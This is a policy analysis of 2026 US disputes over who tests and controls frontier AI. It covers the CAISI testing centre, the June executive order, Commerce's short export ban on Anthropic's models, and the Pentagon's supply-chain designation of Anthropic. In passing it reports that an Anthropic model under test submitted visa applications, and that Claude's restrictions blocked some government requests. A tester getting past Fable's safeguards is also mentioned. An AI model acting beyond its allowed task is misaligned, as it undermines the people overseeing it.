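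- **Arvind Raman.** Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director as well, a department spokesperson told CyberScoop. He was still doing both jobs in November.

Officials and reporters give different reasons for Burns's removal. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the department's account, in which it picked Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was on bad terms. Both accounts could be true if the White House made the decision and the department described it politely. Burns's career was public, so the Post's version would mean that Commerce had not obtained the White House's approval, or that nobody at the White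 House had looked at his record. Either way, he had passed every stage of the department's process before failing a later clearance.

If the Post is right, the White House put loyalty ahead of expertise in an office whose work is unusually technical. There is no evidence that Fall was a weak choice, but he left so soon that the centre lost whatever he had learned.

Fall's reasons for leaving are not public. In an August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote both that Fall resigned and that the White House "abruptly ousted" him (Khanna, 2026). Officials have confirmed only the resignation. Press reports at the time of the letter suggested that a nomination for a permanent director was several weeks away, but nearly three months later the centre still did not have one.

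### Answering to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a 12 October report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. The three would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where decisions about AI are made. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Each official's explanation favoured their own side, as the bargaining account would predict.

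The Commerce official's dates are plausible. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, sent Cairncross and Kratsios a letter asking that the centre be free to publish its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He did not send it to the commerce secretary, who was legally responsible for the centre. Budd evidently believed that the two White House officials could decide the matter.

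Two former officials told the Associated Press that by early November, staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will change or tone down findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that decisions of this importance need nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

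The critics have good reason to worry, but the centre already had little independence. It has no fixed-term director or independent board, and the White House had reportedly removed Burns and halted reports even when the centre formally answered only to Commerce. There is also some support for closer ties to the White House, because the centre's tests had little effect in June, when other officials made the decisions. But access to the White House is useful only if people there want to hear unwelcome results, and the centre's yearly allocation was still $10 million in November.

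Under an informal arrangement, Commerce keeps the money and legal authority while instructions come from elsewhere. The centre's staff could now have Raman as acting director, Kratsios and Cairncross as informal superiors, and Lutnick as the secretary who answers to Congress for them. Since October they have also had to deal with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump has put in charge of coordinating AI policy. If one of their reports is not published, a congressional committee will struggle to find out which of the five stopped it.

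### What the centre has published since June 2026

In June 2026 administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order of that month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Associated Press's November statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong, because NIST's website carries several later publications.

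- **17 July.** An assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judges its overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released about six months earlier.
- **23 July.** The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain, a week after the model's release and three days after Fall's resignation became public. The authors updated it on 12 August.
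- **After 14 August.** A report on GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.
- **After the change to CAISSI.** Advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI help improves a person's performance. The centre is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

All three models are Chinese. That pattern seems to be older than the pause, because every assessment of a named model that NIST lists since June 2025 covers a Chinese one, with American models serving mainly as a comparison. Under the AI Safety Institute, by contrast, staff had published a test of an American model before the model was released. The pause may have stopped reports that the centre was about to publish on American models, or it may have lapsed within weeks, or officials may have exempted Chinese models from it. Budd's letter, which praised the centre's work on Chinese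 models in particular, came 17 days before the GLM-5.2 assessment, but there is no evidence that the letter prompted its publication. In May, before the pause, the department removed a web page section about its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

The gap between instructions and practice is clearer on Chinese censorship. In the Action Plan, Trump's advisers told the centre to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna complained in August that the latest assessments had left this out, and asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September. The published summaries support his complaint. The GLM-5.2 findings cover capabilities and security, and the Kimi K3 tests cover only cyberattacks. Staff may have run the censorship tests and kept the results private, or they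 may not have had time to run them, as they had one week for Kimi K3 and could use only some of their usual tests on it. The words "as appropriate" make either choice defensible. But Trump regards Chinese propaganda as a threat, and the centre, which can measure it, has for now stopped publishing findings on it.

### What a statute would change

No act of Congress sets out what the centre must do, so Lutnick was able to rename it and rewrite its tasks in a single announcement, and a later secretary could close it the same way. Members of Congress have proposed writing it into law, and Transformer described two versions of the proposal in July 2026.

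The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June, would require the centre by law to do the work it does now and would raise its authorised funding to $20 million. Supporters wanted about $100 million, but a House rule bars bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. The act would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into a separate agency within the department. Some members have instead discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with national-security secrets, or to the State or Defense departments.

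The larger Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and have it license private organisations to audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

A law would mainly protect the centre from abolition. Staff might be more willing to join an office that the next secretary cannot close, and companies might invest more in working with it. But a law that only confirms the centre's present tasks would not have saved Burns's job, forced a developer to hand over a model or prevented the pause in June. For that, Congress would have to add a fixed term for the director, a duty on companies to submit models, or a deadline for publishing results. Congress would also have to keep checking that the law was followed, since agencies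 missed all four deadlines in the AI in Government Act of 2020.

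## The 2026 dispute over who judges powerful AI models

The testing centre had few rivals until spring 2026, when a new model from Anthropic alarmed officials well beyond the Commerce Department. Over the next six months, Commerce, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the Treasury and intelligence officials argued over who should judge such models and what the government should do about dangerous ones. The outcome matched none of their original proposals.

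### From a light touch to alarm

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the administration's earlier position through three documents: the Action Plan of July 2025, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. In all three, the administration aimed to beat China, partly by removing regulation it considered burdensome. Trump had revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report their safety tests, so the centre's voluntary agreements were the main way for civilian officials to examine a model before its release.

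Anthropic's Mythos made that arrangement look inadequate. The model could find flaws in software and work out how to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and organisations, to look for vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown vulnerabilities, across every major operating system and web browser. Some cybersecurity experts called the panic premature. But banks and power companies use the same software, and the government had no agreed way to find out which models could attack it.

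### Who should do the testing

Commerce moved first. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that on 5 May the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre evaluate models before release and study them afterwards. The department had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so the centre had terms with five leading developers. Commerce officials argued that only a civilian office could keep the companies' cooperation. If intelligence agencies ran the tests, they said, companies would stop volunteering their models and other countries would see safety testing as a weapon.

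National-security officials replied that the intelligence agencies should evaluate any model capable of serious cyberattacks before its release. Their case was reasonable, since the National Security Agency (NSA) knows things about foreign hackers that it cannot share with most civilian testers. ONCD proposed a large evaluation centre inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies. If ONCD had simply wanted to grow, it would have asked to run the testing itself, but it has only 85 staff and may have preferred to coordinate another office's testers.

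The Treasury became involved because Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive, Axios reported. Bessent also thought that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was acting too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, according to a Politico report quoted in Frazier's *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026). Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. White House aides close to David Sacks wanted nobody to judge the models, because they believed that any regulation would slow American companies.

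Days after the May announcement, the centre's staff were told, without explanation, to take it off NIST's website. Nobody has said publicly who wanted it removed. At the time, other offices were contesting Commerce's claim to the testing role, and the removal took down some of the best public evidence for that claim.

### The order of 2 June

Those who wanted the government to act seemed to have won by 21 May, when Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models. Sacks, who had left his White House post earlier in the year, reportedly talked him out of it. He told Trump that developers were already working with the government, as the centre's testing agreements showed, and that an order might cause the United States to lose its narrow lead over China. Sacks was using Commerce's agreements to argue against giving any office a firmer role. According to Frazier, neither Bessent nor Cairncross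 knew in advance that Trump would postpone the signing.

Politico published a leaked draft the next day. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) pointed out that the text Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to it. If the leaked draft was the one he had refused to sign, he accepted nearly the same policy twelve days later. The more important changes had come earlier. Gizmodo noted that an earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, and The Next Web describes a draft that would have given the testing centre a formal mandate and required developers to report to the government. In the signed order, the review lasts up to 30 days, the centre has no mandate, and developers have no duty to report.

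The Federal Register text divides the main tasks as follows.

| Task | Who leads | Whom they must consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue directives on the cyber defence of civilian agencies | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency (CISA) | Budget office, national security adviser, national cyber director | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |
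| Build classified tests of models' cyber abilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, president's science adviser, NIST | 1 August |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | National cyber director, science adviser, director of CISA, others at Defense | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National cyber director, science adviser, NIST | 1 August |

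The Treasury gained the most from the order, despite having no particular experience of testing AI. It leads the clearinghouse and shares the lead on the tests and the framework. Cairncross must be part of the discussion on every task in the table but leads none of them, although officials had expected him to lead the administration's next steps. The text therefore supports the Wall Street Journal's description of the order, relayed by Gizmodo, as a win for Bessent, but not its claim that Cairncross won too. The intelligence side got the NSA as the judge of which models matter, but not the new evaluation centre that ONCD had proposed. Commerce has a say in the tests and the framework through NIST, but is not among the offices that the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

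This division of work looks like the result of bargaining. A president focused on solving the problem would probably not have put three departments jointly in charge of tests that an existing office was already running. Five companies had agreed to let the testing centre see their models early. Under the June order, officials from other departments would invite those companies to hand over the same kind of model for the same kind of test. Some officials complained to the Journal that a new group was getting the centre's work.

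The two sets of tests would not be identical, because the NSA could use classified knowledge and the new framework also covered the choice of "trusted partners" for early access. But the order does not mention the centre, and Trump could have avoided much of the overlap by adding one sentence that gave it the unclassified part.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the signing, the Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. He had no formal authority over the centre, which was part of Commerce, and the order had left him with only a consulting role, so he had gained more control over it in practice than he had formally.

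Officials reportedly stopped the centre's public reports because of the work of implementing the order and growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A public report could show attackers which models are worth obtaining. Trump's order directs officials to share their classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" and contains nothing about the centre's unclassified work, so the officials who stopped the reports went beyond it. The White House did not defend the instruction directly. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

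Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's efforts to secure critical infrastructure and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked that the centre be as free as possible to publish. He argued that open findings help the many outside researchers who look for weaknesses in AI models, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe products. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together. His argument is good for reports on Chinese models, whose makers will not withdraw them because an American agency keeps quiet, but weaker for an American model whose flaws the developer has not yet fixed.

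Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when officials may share assessments. The grammar allows that reading, because "such a determination" could refer either to the threshold or to the sharing. The senator addressed his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios and sent copies to Bessent, Lutnick, Wiles, the homeland security secretary and the NSA director, probably because he did not know who was in charge.

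### A licence requirement by letter

Commerce had gained little from the June order, but it still had export controls. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick saying it now needed a licence to export its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

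Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a kind of private notice that Commerce had often sent to chip companies selling to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 export-control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other was a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared its models might reach such services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

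Lutnick interpreted both grounds unusually broadly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but he applied it to all foreigners worldwide. He also treated using a model over the internet as receiving an export. BIS had taken the opposite view of ordinary cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. The House passed a bill on remote access in January, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

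*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) shows that the strength of the government's case depended on what it was trying to control.

- A control on the model's weights fits the law best. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so it would not affect ordinary users. It would bar some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.
- A control on dangerous outputs is arguable, because the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and equipment for cyberattacks is one of those items.
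- A control on all foreign access is the most doubtful. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep the dangerous outputs from foreign users.

Outsiders could not at first tell which of these Lutnick had chosen, because the government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* discussed the department's power over exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, which was not one of the grounds he cited. It also called the letter a "remarkable contrast" with the administration's hands-off approach to exporting American models. Lutnick had signed it ten days after Trump declared in an order that his new framework did not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. Lutnick did not technically break the order, because that clause limits only the framework and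 another preserves powers that departments already have. But an ordinary reader of the order would have concluded that no developer would need a licence.

The letter also got less outside review than an ordinary licence application, to which other departments can object. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Pressman and Wildavsky would have expected a decision with so few clearances to move fast. But no other department had a formal chance to ask whether the legal grounds were sound, or whether Anthropic could obey without cutting off its American customers.

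### What the testers found, and how much it counted

The push for action appears to have come from Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon had approached Bessent, and the Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also raised concerns with the White House about the models' safeguards. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that report.

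Rozenshtein sets out incompatible accounts of the problem from Sacks and Anthropic. Sacks said that a trusted partner of the company and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards, that the result was serious enough to help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that a tester had got past the safeguards in a narrow way and got Fable to find a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. They disagree about severity, which a neutral testing office should be able to settle.

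The government had such an office, the testing centre, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the technical capabilities. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the centre's job. Transformer found that the centre's tests of the model had counted for little. It describes the decision as the outcome of a contest for influence among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico lists seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded, none of them from the centre.

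The two accounts can be partly reconciled if officials used the centre's results to support a decision they were already inclined to make. Deciding between them would require a dated memorandum showing whether the centre recommended a ban. None is public, and the centre had by then been instructed not to publish. The developers' documents are of little help either. Transformer found that Anthropic's published safety report on the two models and OpenAI's on its next model, GPT-5.6, list several weaknesses that the British testing institute discovered but none that the American centre discovered.

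### How access came back

The ban lasted 18 days.

- **15 June.** Senior Anthropic engineers went to the Commerce Department to negotiate, and Fall led technical meetings. Lutnick was meanwhile on the sidelines of the G7 summit, discussing wider access to advanced models with other governments.
- **18 June.** House members wrote to Lutnick about what they called a "significant new application" of export control powers to advanced AI, in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026).
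- **26 June.** Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed under control. In return Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
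- **30 June.** Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes.

Transformer reported that Bessent and Wiles had pressed Commerce to reopen access, while Ryan Baasch, an economic aide who shared Sacks's views, pushed for terms that suited industry. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick credited the reversal partly to BIS's evaluation of the risks that the models "now" presented. Neither he nor Kessler explained what had changed in 18 days. Two weeks later Kessler described assessment as the centre's job. Perhaps the centre judges what a model can do and BIS judges who might get hold of it.

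An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had already sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. With the controls gone, a judge may never decide the point, and the department can impose similar controls again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the June order. That weakens the order's description of the route as voluntary. OpenAI seems to have understood this early. On 26 June, the day of Anthropic's partial exemption, a developer that Mayer Brown does not name, evidently OpenAI, announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had received no letter.

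Trump did not publicly object to any of this, and Lutnick stood beside him at the G7 press conference. The ban is therefore better evidence that the president's declared position had stopped guiding officials than that they were defying him. An official could have cited the June order as a reason to leave Anthropic alone, or the alarm that produced the order as a reason to stop the company.

### The September accord and its dates

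Trump returned to voluntary measures on 29 September, when he and six companies signed the accord on internal controls and outside audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory framework and also calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump praised the companies for "self-policing" and promised the same day never to "stifle" AI, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories left open turning the steps into law later. The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps.

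On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and treasury secretaries and Sacks among its other members. Intelligence officials thus gained a leadership role that the June order had not given them, but not the evaluation centre that ONCD had wanted.

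The members have 120 days from adopting their charter to report on AI's risks and on what the federal government should do about them. They adopted it on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, so the report is due on 12 February 2027. They also asked the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks had joined earlier in the year, to study the risks. By then the group had already taken its first "action", after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

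The accord included no dates. Task force members agreed on some with the companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing, and the White House published them that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| By the end of | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan and schedule for building technical controls |
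| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and "aim to" convene independent directors to review its compliance |

The companies had four weeks to find an auditor, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The auditor cannot do much before the end of January, because companies need not have any standards to check against until then. Each company apparently writes its own standards. The controls should include ways to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, but a company could meet that aim with strict or very loose rules.

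Nobody in government has a clear duty to check compliance. The commitments the White House published do not include giving the auditor's findings to any official, so a company's own directors will be the first to judge it. Clayton can call the companies to another meeting, but his office collects and coordinates intelligence and cannot inspect American firms. The testing centre has the technical staff to check compliance but no published role in doing so.

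Ferguson has the best legal tool. A company that publicly promises an audit and doesn't hold one may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC can sue companies for deception. The commission has shown no sign yet that it intends to, and it would have trouble proving deception if a company had promised only to "aim" for something. Until someone takes on the job, outsiders can verify the plan that each company must announce by 31 December, but they can verify the auditor only if the company names one.

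### Office and personality

Several officials in this dispute took positions that anyone in their job would probably have taken. Commerce officials defended a voluntary scheme whose clients were AI companies, national-security officials wanted classified tests, and the treasury secretary worried about banks. The ban came from Commerce because no other department could stop a company from serving customers abroad with a single letter. Anyone who wanted Anthropic stopped quickly therefore had to go through Lutnick.

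Lutnick's decision to use the power is harder to explain by his position. His department had spent May arguing that companies' trust was essential to testing, and Anthropic had been one of the centre's partners since 2024. According to Axios, he had been out of favour at the White House and the letter put him "back in the game", so he might have had a personal reason to welcome the chance. Others also wanted action, and Transformer's account gives him a smaller part than his signature suggests.

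ONCD was weak for both reasons. Congress gave the director duties but few powers apart from those of the president, and John Costello and Mark Montgomery warned at the outset that his influence would depend on the president's confidence, according to Frazier. Cairncross also told senators before his confirmation that he had no technical background in cybersecurity. A director in that office might be expected to press for a quick response to a cyber threat, but he was reportedly the cautious one. Frazier recommends giving the director "primary responsibility" by law, as Congress did for the president's trade negotiator. That might have prevented the argument over who led in May, but it would not have prevented Sacks's conversation with Trump, because Sacks had no office in the dispute, only access to the president.

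Hostility to Anthropic may also have shaped the ban. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with the company, celebrated it, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But two of the most powerful people in the administration pressed for Anthropic's return, and OpenAI also ended up releasing its next model in stages. The ban was harsher than a staged release, but it was temporary.

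Bessent's role is the best example of a personal advantage that became an official one. Amazon went to him although his department did not test AI, and Axios' sources attribute his influence to the trust that companies and infrastructure operators had in him. Trump's June order then gave the Treasury an official role, so any successor will inherit the clearinghouse and a joint lead on testing, even if Amazon would not have called them.

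## The Defense Department and its AI suppliers

Commerce's export ban on Anthropic lasted 18 days in June 2026, but the company's dispute with the Defense Department began months earlier and is still in court. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, buys AI rather than regulating it. Its secretary can give orders directly to the offices concerned, and nearly everyone in it accepts the same mission, to fight and win wars. Officials therefore want tools that come without conditions from the seller, and procurement rules largely determine how quickly they get them.

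### From an instruction to a working tool

In a strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. The department had opened a website, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 to give about three million military, civilian and contract personnel access to such models for unclassified work. An AI tool must pass through four stages before staff can use it.

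The budget process limits how quickly the Defense Department can carry out an order to adopt AI. Officials start planning a year's spending about two years ahead, and Congress provides the money in separate accounts for research, purchases and operations. Large transfers between accounts need the consent of congressional committees. When Congress passes a stopgap instead of a full budget, the department generally cannot start new programmes. An official told to adopt AI within months therefore has to find money that Congress has already approved for a similar purpose.

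An ordinary federal purchase involves a published request, competing bids and time for the losers to protest. For prototypes, Congress lets the Defense Department use a looser contract called an other transaction agreement, which avoids most of the usual purchasing rules and can lead to a larger order without a new competition. In July 2025, Anthropic received a two-year agreement of this kind worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements of the same size. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, which left individual offices to work out many of the terms themselves.

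The third stage is security approval. A designated official reviews how the system handles data and signs an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk on the department's behalf. Approval for GenAI.mil covers sensitive but unclassified information, and a model needs a separate approval before it can run on a secret network. The suppliers and methods of deployment also differ between GenAI.mil and secret networks (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

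Defense Department lawyers check contract terms, privacy rules, limits on collecting information about Americans, and any use in weapons. A 2023 directive required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that senior officials approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. In January 2026 Hegseth tried to remove one source of legal argument by directing officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of a later court opinion. The department's lawyers would still decide what was lawful, but a supplier could no longer forbid a lawful use.

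Nextgov reported that GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, more than half of the people it was meant for. New models arrived more slowly. The department announced in December 2025 that xAI's Grok would join the site early in 2026, and OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would follow. Both came online around the end of August. The department already had agreements with both companies, so security approval or technical work probably took most of the time.

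The user count is also a poor measure of how much work staff do with the site. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once, a rule that would raise the count whether or not the AI helped. Another needed four hours on government systems for work that took 20 minutes at home with a paid subscription to Anthropic's Claude. That official blamed the site's limits, such as having no connection to email and no way to build AI agents, rather than the quality of its models. Access to agent-building tools may vary by office, since a Navy photograph from July shows the GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build agents.

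### What the department wanted and what Anthropic refused

Claude was the first advanced AI model on the government's classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud business, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept a term allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

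The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said that the two prohibited categories had a large grey area, and that negotiating each use or having Claude unexpectedly block one was unworkable. The complaint had some basis. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing the court opinion, that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation then under way. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, added that relying on one model had been a mistake.

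Anthropic replied that it was refusing only two uses and wanted to keep serving the military in others. "Lawful" is a weak safeguard when the law predates the technology. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) explains that the Pentagon can already collect information on people, from social media posts to concealed-carry permits, and that privacy advocates fear AI would let officials use such records to target civilians on a large scale. The company had also stated its limits in its contract, and a customer who dislikes a seller's terms can buy from someone else.

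The last point is the hardest for the department to answer. The department could have ended the contract and moved to a competitor, which is roughly what it eventually did. A source told Axios that senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed a public fight.

### What a supply-chain designation does

About an hour before the deadline on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth then announced on X that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Three days later, the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026) that neither post cited a legal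 authority.

The law does not go nearly as far as Hegseth's post. A supply-chain designation lets officials keep a company's products out of certain government systems and the contracts that supply them. Justice Department lawyers conceded in court that, under one of the two designations, contractors could still use Claude for commercial customers and other federal agencies, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The lawyers also conceded that contractors could use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the department separately told them not to. Microsoft kept Anthropic's models available to customers other than the Defense Department, according to The Jerusalem Post.

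On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., which alone can hear such cases |
| First decision | Judge suspended the designation, 26 March | Panel declined to suspend it, 8 April |
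| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
| Result | Judge permanently blocked the designation | Designation stands |

The appeals judges made their April decision by weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage the supply of AI during a war, MeriTalk reported. The United States was fighting Iran at the time.

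In August Judge Rita Lin found that Hegseth had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic, based on what she called an "empty invocation of national security". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she saw no meaningful threat in its products. Her order left the department free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

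The September case depended on how to read the verbs in the 2018 act, which defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress meant spies and saboteurs. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to decline to allow, so a company's motive does not matter. He also accepted that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the act as a response to deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

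The reading in her dissent seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a list that begins with sabotage. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by the technology trade group CCIA, warns that under the majority's reading, any contractor that openly enforces limits on its product could count as a risk. But the majority could point to a real operational problem, since a model that stops working during a mission harms the mission whatever its maker intended.

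On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national-security officials, including Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan, supported the request. They called the designation a pretext because Hegseth had announced the penalty on social media before his department produced any formal justification. The petition still appears to be pending.

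### Who kept using Claude

The military kept using Claude for months after the announcement. Days after Hegseth's post, it was still a key part of the campaign in Iran, according to Washington Post sources cited by Capital Brief. The model was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analysing intelligence and choosing targets. Palantir had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's tools.

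On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, by 2 September. Three months later, officials were still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago", but he did not explain what the 90% measured.

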